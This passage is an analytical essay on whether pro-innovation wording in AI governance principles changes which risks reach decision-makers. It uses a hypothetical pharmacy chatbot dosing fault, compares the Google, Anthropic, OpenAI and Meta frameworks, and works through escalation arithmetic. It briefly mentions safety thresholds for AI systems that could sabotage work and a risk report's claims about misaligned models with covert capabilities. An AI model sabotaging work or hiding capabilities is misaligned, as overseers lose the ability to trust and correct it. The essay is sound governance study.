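# How Pro-Innovation Language in AI Governance Principles Affects Which Risks Are Escalated

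## Innovation mandates in AI governance and the path of a risk report

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and government agencies that use it, often have written governance principles for deciding what to build, release or adopt. Many of these principles require staff to find and manage risks. Many also contain an innovation mandate, an instruction to develop, adopt or release AI faster or more boldly, and the same employees have to follow both. Does the innovation mandate change which risks reach the people with the power to act on them, or what those people decide?

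The mandate can be indirect, and it often takes the form of pro-innovation framing, which is wording that presents innovation as a goal of governance and caution as a drawback that someone has to justify. The same mixture also appears outside AI. Under NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), the US space agency's binding rules on risk, executives must communicate principles that "increase decision velocity" while keeping within the limits of risk that the leadership has agreed to take.

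### Where the phrase "pro-innovation" comes from

The British government did much to establish the phrase "pro-innovation" in AI policy. *UK government adopts pro-innovation approach in new AI white paper*, a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reproduces the government's account. In that account, ministers committed in the National AI Strategy to "a pro-innovation national position on governing and regulating AI" and outlined that position in a 2022 policy paper. The phrase then appeared in the title of a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which Rishi Sunak's government presented to Parliament that March.

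The white paper defines "pro-innovation" as "enabling rather than stifling responsible innovation". It also defines "proportionate" as avoiding unnecessary burdens on businesses and regulators, and "trustworthy" as addressing real risks and fostering public trust to encourage people to adopt AI. Under these definitions, risk control is important largely because it encourages adoption. However, ministers wrote the paper for regulators, so it supplied vocabulary but no rules that company employees had to follow.

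The word "innovation" can also refer to improving safety. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of a voluntary code for companies with the most advanced general-purpose models, has a "Principle of Innovation in AI Safety and Security". It encourages those companies to invent better safety methods, and the precautionary principle comes directly after it. Counting how often a document uses the word would therefore reveal little, because its effect depends on which activity staff are supposed to speed up.

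An older phrase, "pro-innovation bias", comes from Everett Rogers, who studied how new technologies spread. In *Contributions and Criticisms of Diffusion Research*, a chapter of the 1983 edition of his book *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers used it for the assumption in most such research that everyone in a social system should adopt an innovation quickly, without altering or rejecting it. He gave several causes, including that organisations that promote innovations had paid for much of the research, and that rejected innovations leave few traces to study, whereas successful ones leave adoption figures.

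Rogers described a bias that scholars seldom stated, and he thought this made it more dangerous. An innovation mandate is stated openly, but his point that failures leave fewer traces than successes still applies. A product launch leaves a public record, whereas a risk report dropped early may leave almost none, so anyone who later studies these decisions sees mainly the risks that were escalated.

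### One report, from the tester to the executive

In a hypothetical case, a company is a week away from releasing an AI assistant for pharmacies that answers parents' questions about doses of children's medicine. Under the company's governance principles, staff must identify and manage risks before release, and should bring useful AI to customers as fast as they can. A tester notices that in four of 300 test conversations, the assistant reads a child's weight given in pounds as kilograms and more than doubles the dose.

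The tester has to decide whether to record this as an ordinary bug, a known limitation in the release notes, or a formal risk. The choice depends largely on how the organisation defines a risk. NASA defines it as the potential to fall short of "explicitly established and stated objectives", and includes cost and schedule alongside safety. Under a definition like that, an organisation's list of objectives determines what can count as a risk. If the list includes fast release, a late release is a risk too, formally of the same kind as a wrong dose. The choice also depends on whether staff must show that a system is safe or that it is dangerous. Four bad answers in 300 are enough to undermine a claim that the assistant is safe, but may seem too few to prove, within a week, that it is dangerous.

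The tester may then tell a manager or stay silent. Employee silence means withholding a concern because speaking up seems useless or dangerous. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) modelled this reluctance in software projects, where it can allow a failing project to continue. The company's wording could affect the tester's choice by hinting at how the manager will react. A tester who has just read that customers are waiting may expect impatience. Organisations can check for this problem. The European Commission's code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns and internal reporting channels that people use.

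Suppose the manager passes the report to a reviewer. The reviewer is a responsible AI practitioner, an employee whose work includes finding or reducing harms from AI products, and can do one of three things with it:

- escalate it, which means passing it up to someone with the power to stop or change the work;
- defer it, which means putting off action on the risk, in this case until the first software update three weeks after launch;
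- let it drop.

The criteria in a governance document matter most to the reviewer. The document may or may not make clear which problems are launch-blocking, meaning that staff must fix them before release. It may also provide for a waiver, a formal permission to skip a required risk-management step. Vague criteria can delay a serious case even without an innovation mandate. Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026), in *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, describe a global bank where high-risk fraud cases waited because the criteria for escalating them were unclear. The delays shrank after the bank standardised its rules on when to suppress, investigate or escalate an alert, but it also reassigned responsibilities at the same time, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the new rules alone. When criteria are vague, the reviewer has to interpret them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) notes that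 practitioners decide how to interpret internal policy when nobody is accountable for turning principles into outcomes. A sentence about speed might then lead the reviewer to defer a doubtful case.

If the reviewer escalates, an executive chooses between delay and risk acceptance. Delay means postponing the work or the release because of a risk. Risk acceptance means that someone with the authority to do so decides to go ahead knowing that a risk remains. AI companies have published two kinds of rule that bear directly on this choice. A benefit test allows a risk if the expected benefits are judged to outweigh it. A competitor clause lets a company's safety requirements depend on what rival developers do.

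Rules about who signs off on a risk and what they must document also matter. NASA makes one individual, never a committee, responsible for each risk acceptance. Companies that follow the European code may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, and they must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

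Developers seem to have given more thought to the final go/no-go decision than to the steps before it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on their frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for severe risks from their most capable models. Within decision-making, the protocols for go/no-go decisions were strongest. Escalation procedures varied considerably, and nine of the twelve companies scored 25% or less on making clear who owns a risk.

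Deferral and delay are easy to confuse because both put something off. In the pharmacy case, deferral means that the assistant launches on the planned day with the fault and is repaired three weeks later, so parents receive wrong doses in the meantime. Delay means that the launch is moved back three weeks and the fault is repaired first, which avoids this.

If the junior reviewer defers the report and the executive never hears of it, the product launches with the fault without anyone in authority having knowingly accepted the risk. NASA's definition of risk acceptance covers this case, because acceptance "can be deliberate or not", depending on whether the decision-makers recognised the risk or it stayed hidden from them. A count of the risks that executives signed for would leave out the pharmacy fault.

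### Three possible relations between wording and decisions

Even if the faulty assistant went on sale and the company's principles called for speed, these two facts together would prove very little, because at least three explanations fit them.

An innovation clause changes a reviewer's behaviour if the reviewer has read it and would otherwise have escalated the risk. The best test would randomly assign different wordings to employees, hold the manager, deadline and fault constant, and compare what the employees do. In a working organisation, the closest alternative is to study a clause that reaches some units before others, counting reports at each level from the testers upwards before and after it arrives. Any effect should also appear at the stage where the clause applies. For example, a new burden of proof should change what testers report, while a new benefit test should change what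 executives accept.

There is some reason to doubt that reading a set of principles does much to change people's decisions. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to moral dilemmas from their field. The experimenters found no evidence that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, influenced the answers. This result applies only partly to innovation mandates. A mandate comes from the reader's employer and pushes in the same direction as deadlines, while the code comes from an outside body and asks for care, which deadlines work against.

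Alternatively, the text may simply reflect what leaders already want. If the chief executive calls for speed at every meeting, deleting the sentence that calls for it would change nothing. Signs of this would be decisions that change before the document does, or that change under a new leader while the document stays the same. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles. Leadership commitment and written principles were both associated with more responsible practice, with some practices up to fourteen times more likely. But committed leaders are presumably also the ones who issue principles, so a survey taken at one moment cannot easily separate the effects of the two. Competition creates a similar problem, since a company with a rival close behind may both write bolder principles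 and ship sooner.

Both accounts can be true. The tester in the pharmacy case has probably never met the chief executive. If the tester learns what the executive wants from the document, then the sentence both reports a wish and changes behaviour. It remains to be established whether the tester would have learned of the wish anyway, through targets, bonuses or a manager's tone.

The remaining possibility is that executives use the text to justify decisions they have already made. An executive might decide on Thursday to launch because the quarter's revenue depends on it, and a memo on Friday might then cite the principle about bringing AI to customers. Dated drafts and messages could reveal this. So could selective quotation, if the clause appears only in the files of products that went ahead, even though it applied equally to products that waited. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin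 and colleagues, 2023) applies a related sociological idea, decoupling, to technology companies. In decoupling, an organisation adopts formal policies to win legitimacy with outsiders, while its daily practice diverges from them.

Written reasons like those the European code requires would help an investigator only somewhat, because a company writes them to defend going ahead. A clause that a company first uses as an excuse can also reduce later escalation, because staff who saw it used to excuse one launch may not bother to escalate the next fault.

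### The case for pro-innovation wording

Delaying a useful AI tool can harm people. The UK government gave the example of breast cancer screening, where radiologists check every mammogram twice, which delays diagnosis. A British company was testing AI for the second check so that more patients could be screened faster. If a reviewer holds such a tool back for six months over a minor fault, some patients wait longer for a diagnosis. A risk process that covers only the harms of release will miss this, because nobody files a report about a patient whom a product failed to reach. The government's white paper therefore said that regulators should weigh the risks of using AI against the opportunities missed by not using it. Regulators had told the government that risk assessments should include failure to exploit AI. Even Rogers, in criticising pro-innovation bias, quoted J. D. Eveland's remark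 that encouraging the spread of good innovations "can be viewed as virtually a public duty".

Wording that presents risk review as part of making a good product might also bring staff in earlier. Staff who know review only as the thing that stops launches have a reason to keep their projects away from it, or to describe them as less risky than they are. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them ethics workers at technology companies, and found that interventions that might have stalled a launch were at risk of going unaddressed. Lanzolla and colleagues similarly argue that governance can enable growth, and they warn of premature shutdowns caused by excessive caution. Their core evidence is interviews with people responsible for AI governance and related decisions, who may be inclined to view governance favorably.

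Commercial aims do not always override concerns about risk. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), practitioners assessed several AI product ideas together, discussing business goals and ethical risks at the same time. The ethical risks often took precedence, and the practitioners rejected some ideas mainly because of them. These were early-stage ideas, though, and a company loses far less by dropping one than by stopping a finished product a week before launch.

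The drawbacks of delay give an executive good reason to think twice before postponing a release, but they give a tester much less reason to keep quiet, because a report by itself delays very little. The effect of pro-innovation wording therefore depends heavily on whom it addresses. If the wording reserves the benefit test for a named executive, the tester's duty to report doesn't change. A general call for speed also reaches testers, managers and reviewers, and each of them may apply it to a decision they have no authority to make.

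## What AI companies' governance documents say about benefits, rivals and who decides

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all published governance principles, and each divides decisions between reviewers and executives differently. Google's AI Principles apply to everything it builds with AI, while the main documents from the other three are frontier safety frameworks, which are much narrower. The companies often revise these documents, and comparing versions shows which promises they changed.

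### Which risks the rules cover

The pharmacy assistant that gives children the wrong dose would almost certainly fall outside the frontier frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if there is also a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the AI capability behind it. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research.

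OpenAI's reason for the high bar is that the gravest risks should get attention in proportion to their size. This makes sense for a small group of senior reviewers, who could not do their work if every wrong answer reached them. But a high bar also lets a company remove a risk from the process through how it defines the criteria. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters, out of the framework because it did not meet the criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

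A year later, legal requirements led OpenAI to cover something similar again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian law and the European Commission's code. The framework covers "harmful manipulation" and defines risk to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore has two published thresholds for severe risk, and the lower one is in the document it wrote for regulators. But OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand, so a manipulation problem is more likely to reach senior staff once the product is on sale.

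Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is similarly narrow. It covers catastrophic risks, such as existential threats, and sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research. Anthropic deals with other harms in separate policies.

At Google, the pharmacy fault would go through ordinary product review. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), experts review AI launches against responsibility standards guided by the AI Principles. The wording of those principles could therefore affect how a reviewer handles an everyday fault.

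### What a risk is weighed against

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. They set out seven objectives and listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Under the first objective, being socially beneficial, Google said it would proceed where "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides".

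In February 2025 Google replaced this text with three principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google kept the benefit test almost word for word and still promises to develop AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks. But it moved the test under bold innovation and removed the list of excluded applications. International law and human rights remain in the text as standards that human oversight should follow.

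Benefits therefore have to outweigh harms by about as much as before, but reviewers have to apply this test to more cases. In 2018, a reviewer could reject a proposal for a weapon because weapons were on Google's list. Under the 2025 text, the reviewer has to argue that the benefits are too small, usually against colleagues who know the project better. However, the 2018 list's item on overall harm already had a benefit test, so Google could go ahead with a harmful technology if the benefits were large enough.

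Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis announced the new principles in a blog post that referred to a global competition for AI leadership. Competition could therefore explain both the new wording and any bolder decisions that followed.

Google's 2026 report goes further than the principles in presenting innovation as part of responsibility. In its foreword, Laurie Richardson, the vice president for trust and safety, writes that responsibility "is not only about stopping bad outcomes" and also means giving people broad access to AI. By this definition, a reviewer who holds back a useful product fails at one part of the job while doing another. The report also describes a case where Google moved slowly, putting its AI for detecting diabetic eye disease through a large study in India and Thailand and obtaining European certification as a medical device before the wider rollout.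 Medical regulation required some of those steps, so the example is weak evidence of what Google's own wording would have achieved.

Anthropic introduced its benefit test more recently, in version 3 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026. Since then, the company has published a Risk Report every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic must explain whether it believes that the risks it has identified "are justified by corresponding benefits", and if so why. Outsiders can then dispute that explanation. Unlike Google, Anthropic does not require the benefits to be substantially larger than the risks.

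Anthropic's policy requires more evidence about risks than about the benefits they are weighed against. The company has to describe its threat models, test results and safeguards, and how well the safeguards work. It also has to give its reasoning about benefits, but the policy does not specify how to measure them or who should check the estimate. Google's principles do not provide a method for this assessment either. An executive who wants to launch could therefore assert a large benefit more easily than a reviewer could establish a large risk.

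OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no explicit benefit test. Reviewers consider a model's capabilities, the harm that could follow, the safeguards, and the risk that other developers' models already pose. In the surrounding text, OpenAI introduces each dangerous capability alongside its benefits, for example that biological knowledge can lead to cures as well as weapons. The executives who make the final decision may still weigh benefits, but OpenAI has published no rule on how much benefit would be enough.

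Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, as first published in February 2025, stated that the company would consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release advanced AI. It did not say by how much one had to outweigh the other. Its most serious risk category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons. A model would presumably be less likely to fall into that category if other available tools could enable the same outcome, so Meta's definition of a risk depended partly on what others had released.

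### How Anthropic tied its commitments to its rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. In version 2, published in October 2024, the company still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Those safeguards had to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers were doing. If Anthropic could not build them in time, it would have to pause.

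Version 3 replaced that commitment with a list of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out by itself and a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can get the result they would all prefer. It argues that the danger to society depends on all the advanced models in the world. If one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The world could then be less safe than if the careful developer had continued.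 Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

*Time* magazine described the rewrite as the end of Anthropic's central safety pledge. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors went ahead.

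Kaplan's reply is partly persuasive, because a promise to stop does little good if stopping would just give a less careful company the lead. But any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The argument also depends on a pause having little influence on other companies. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic says it hopes to spread its recommendations partly through "example-setting", which can only work if rivals respond to what it does.

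The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, gave version 3 a mixed verdict, and the text supports it. The new reports disclose more than the old policy required. Anthropic must say when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. It must also publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, and it acknowledges that these goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". But Anthropic does not have to stop anything if it misses a goal.

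### When the competitor clauses apply

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, which has three clauses about competitors, still includes some duty to delay. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay its work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

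These clauses do not cover the situation in which pressure to hurry is probably greatest. Suppose that two rivals are a few months behind Anthropic and one of them has weak safeguards. Neither of the clauses with a firm duty to delay applies, because Anthropic has no secure lead and not all of its competitors have strong protections. Anthropic has partly addressed this gap. Since version 3.1, of April 2026, the policy has said that the company may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the choice with its executives.

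The clauses also depend on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly largely because of automation. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress constant.

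Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A document dated the day before stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But Appendix A applies only if Anthropic has a model that meets the threshold or will "imminently" develop one, and Anthropic decides what counts as imminent.

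Anthropic's clauses can oblige the company to do more if its rivals are careful or its lead is secure. OpenAI's competitor clause instead says the company may require less of itself if another developer releases, without comparable safeguards, a model with High or Critical capability, OpenAI's two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI argues that such a release could make the world so much more dangerous that its own safeguards would achieve less.

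To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. The requirement to stay more protective prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level, although the gap could be small. The announcement would at least tell outsiders when the rule changed, which they would not know if an executive quietly took competition into account.

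In ordinary reviews of a model's safeguards, OpenAI's reviewers also consider the "baseline risk" from similar models that other companies have already released. This does not require a public announcement, so it could affect a recommendation long before the conditions of the formal clause are met. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, has no equivalent clause allowing weaker safeguards. It requires OpenAI to add protections or withhold the model if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level.

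### Who has to prove what

All of these companies place at least part of the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy replaced a fixed set of tests with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Version 3 still recommends that the industry provide strong arguments that a model is safe, but Anthropic often promises less for its own conduct. It expects to meet the industry standard on ordinary chemical and biological weapons but doesn't guarantee it, and on automated research it doesn't guarantee how safe its AI will be.

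In practice, Anthropic's staff still write their reports as arguments for safety. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Each claim is specific enough for a critic to challenge. The staff who write the report also assess whether its argument succeeds, at least until it reaches its reviewers.

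OpenAI's reviewers assess models in two stages, and the second sets a higher burden of proof. They first decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. If it scores below preset levels on automated tests, they may conclude that it has not and recommend no further action. If it has, they can recommend release only if they are confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with dangerous abilities that the tests miss could therefore avoid the second stage.

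According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious at the first stage, treating a model as over a threshold because staff could not rule out that it was, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks in a model called Astra, and it paused activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical level only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Had it waited for confirmation before acting, those activities could have continued for more than three weeks.

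The standards remain vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google's test of whether safeguards "appropriately" reduce risks and Anthropic's "strong argument" standard have the same problem. Numerical standards would be hard to write for dangers that nobody has seen yet, and Anthropic says it gave up detailed lists of future controls because they proved too rigid. But words like "appropriately" and "sufficiently" leave a reviewer to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and that decision is the one a general call for speed can most easily affect.

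### Who can overrule a safety recommendation

At OpenAI, the reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group receives the results of every required capability test, so testers don't have to decide whether a bad score is worth escalating. But dangers that no test covers reach the group only if staff consider them noteworthy.

The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate, but it cannot block a launch. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A member who often recommended delay would need the people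 whose launches were delayed to reappoint them.

The framework also instructs the group to make its proposals for further action as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is harmless if it only means choosing a filter over a three-month delay when both would work equally well. But if the filter would probably work and the delay would almost certainly work, a member might recommend the filter because it is less disruptive, and the chief executive would never receive a recommendation to delay. This instruction is the closest thing to an innovation mandate in the procedure, and it applies to the advisers, whose job is to describe the risk.

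OpenAI's board can check the chief executive by reversing decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. The power to reverse a decision is most useful if the committee learns of a disagreement before release. OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, but its published procedure does not require leadership to tell the board each time it rejects the group's advice.

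Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on the company's Risk Reports. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. Those comments go to the two decision-makers with the draft, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. A reviewer's objection can therefore reach people above the chief executive even if the chief executive rejects it. At least 200 employees see the complete report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular security clearance saw it, but most of them now get a version with minimal redactions.

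The rule changes if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the report, so executives cannot make the decision alone. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. This design is unusual because competition normally gives executives a reason to decide faster and consult fewer people.

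Outside reviewers have less influence on timing. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for one. The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

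Google has published less about how it handles disagreements. A forum at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, approves model releases, while other forums and central risk experts review the many applications built on the models. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The council advises on long-term questions about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. In describing these bodies, Google does not explain who decides when a risk expert opposes a launch that a product manager wants, or whether the expert can escalate the objection. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team could approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards.

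### The four companies compared

| Company | Risks covered | What a risk is weighed against | What those in favour must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Harms from any AI product | Benefits, which must be substantially larger | Safeguards reduce risks "appropriately" | Launch review forums |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risks | Benefits, with no set margin; sometimes rivals' models | A reasoned case in a public report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if rivals are central to the case |
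| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or injuries, or similar economic damage | Rivals' models; no stated benefit test | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Chief executive or delegate; board may reverse |
| Meta (2025) | Catastrophic cyber, chemical and biological risks | Benefits, with no set margin | The model gives no significant help towards a catastrophe | A leadership team |

The published rules don't show how much any of this affects a reviewer's work. Companies write them partly for regulators, customers and critics, and a tester may work from a quite different internal checklist. The rules also go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, with Astra possibly at that level, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company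 needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was still under way. OpenAI's staff therefore had to handle the first model that might be Critical with stricter measures that were not yet in the framework.

A company can also reorganise the people who apply a rule without changing the rule. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The April 2025 framework is unchanged either way, but a tester with a worrying result would need to know whether there was still a team to send it to.

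## How an innovation mandate could change what gets reported

Companies differ in what they ask reviewers to weigh against a risk, and simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose the fault in the pharmacy assistant has a probability p of causing a loss L, which includes injuries, lawsuits and a recall. A report would prevent the loss, but acting on it would cost D, mostly for repairs and a later launch. The expected loss from leaving the fault alone is pL. A reviewer who wants the best overall result should therefore escalate when pL is greater than D, or equivalently when p is greater than D/L.

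### How counting lost benefits raises the threshold

If L is $100 million and D is $2 million, the threshold is 2%. A 5% risk is well above it, because spending $2 million averts an expected loss of $5 million. Suppose the company's principles also require staff to count the benefit that customers lose when a launch is late, and the product team puts this at $8 million. Acting on the report then seems to cost $10 million, so the threshold rises to 10% and the reviewer no longer escalates the 5% risk, even though the fault is as dangerous as before.

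Whether the reviewer is right to stay silent depends on how much of the $8 million in lost benefits is real. If all of it is, the repair would cost $10 million in total to avert an expected loss of $5 million, so silence saves $5 million on average. If none of it is, the repair would cost only $2 million, so silence loses $3 million on average. The break-even point is a real benefit of $3 million. A product team could easily estimate more than that when the real figure is lower, for example by counting three weeks of sales as lost when most customers would just buy three weeks later.

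Even a correct estimate doesn't always justify silence, because the calculation is based on a report leading straight to a delay, and somebody can usually investigate first. Suppose an executive could spend $100,000 to learn for certain whether the fault would cause the loss. In 95% of cases it would not, and the product launches on time. In the other 5%, the company spends $10 million to avoid losing $100 million. The report is then worth $4.4 million on average, even with the full $8 million counted. A benefit test that makes sense for launch decisions can therefore still be a bad rule for deciding whether to report a problem.

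Other kinds of clause affect different parts of the calculation. If a company counts only the harm its model adds beyond what rivals' models would cause anyway, L shrinks, and halving L raises the original threshold from 2% to 4%. Requiring reviewers to prove danger affects p, because they may treat a 5% estimate as zero.

### The reporter's own sum, and the managers above

For the tester personally, reporting is worthwhile if the value the tester places on a repair, multiplied by the chance of being heeded, exceeds the personal cost. Say the tester would give up $10,000 to see the fault repaired, and expects annoying the manager to do $2,000 worth of damage to future pay and goodwill. With a 30% chance of being heeded, reporting is worth $3,000 and the tester speaks up. If the innovation mandate convinces the tester that the chance is only 15%, reporting is worth $1,500 and the tester keeps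 quiet.

When deciding whether to report a risk, testers weigh the company's losses only to the extent that they care about them, so a risk far above the company's threshold can still go unreported. Wording can also encourage reporting. A rule that a named executive must answer every report in writing would probably make testers think their reports are more likely to be heeded, even if the rest of the document focuses on speed.

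A tester's report may have to pass through several managers before it reaches an executive. If each of three managers passes on 90% of reports, 73% reach the executive. If each passes on 70%, only 34% do, so a fairly small change in each manager's habits more than halves what the executive sees. Managers may also have their own reasons for dropping a report. *Problem and Dilemma Identification and Formulation as the Most Critical Element* (Pashiardis, 1995) cites research suggesting that people at different levels of an organisation select and pass on information according to their political or other goals.

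The 34% figure assumes that the managers decide independently. If all three apply the same test, a report that gets past one will get past the others, and 70% will reach the executive. Some filtering is useful, since many reports are false alarms. But an executive who receives 34 reports out of 100 can't tell whether the managers dropped the trivial ones or the awkward ones, and may take the low number as a sign that moving fast is safe.

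### When launches are easier to measure than safety

A manager can easily check whether a product launched on time, but a week spent looking for faults may produce nothing to count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how an employer should pay someone whose job combines some tasks that are easy to measure and others that are not. In one of their examples, a teacher's pay depends on test scores, and critics of such schemes expect the teacher to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

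In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and extra effort on one can make effort on the other harder. A bonus for the measured task then gets the employer more of that work but less of the other. The best size for the bonus depends on the value of the extra work minus the value of the work it displaces. For example, an extra hour of launch preparation might be worth $100 to the company but displace half an hour of fault-finding worth $150. The company would lose $50, so it should pay no launch bonus, even if it can measure launches perfectly.

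Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a contractor remodelling a house. The homeowner can easily measure whether the contractor finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. They proved that the homeowner should pay a fixed amount, because any bonus for speed would draw all of the contractor's effort away from detail. They suggested that such bonuses are common in commercial construction because commercial buyers can specify and check quality. By the same logic, a launch bonus would do less damage at a company with good tests for faults.

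Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus and are willing to divide it however their employer prefers. A tester on a fixed salary might therefore spend an afternoon on faults or on launch preparation, depending on which the company's principles emphasise. If the company pays a bonus for launches, the bonus would outweigh the principles, and deleting the innovation mandate would change little. This suggests looking for the effects of wording mainly where pay does not already favour speed.

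An employer can also address the problem by dividing the work differently. In the model, the best arrangement is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and to reward only the first strongly. Restrictions can also replace rewards. A separate risk team and a list of launch-blocking problems would apply these ideas. But the tester who prepares the assistant for launch is often the one who notices the fault, and a separate reviewer will learn of it only if the tester reports it. Paying testers for each report would not solve this, since they could submit trivial ones.

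### Rules that have little to do with daily work

A mandate can't divert anyone's effort if nobody follows it. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how formal rules become separated from daily work, which is called decoupling.

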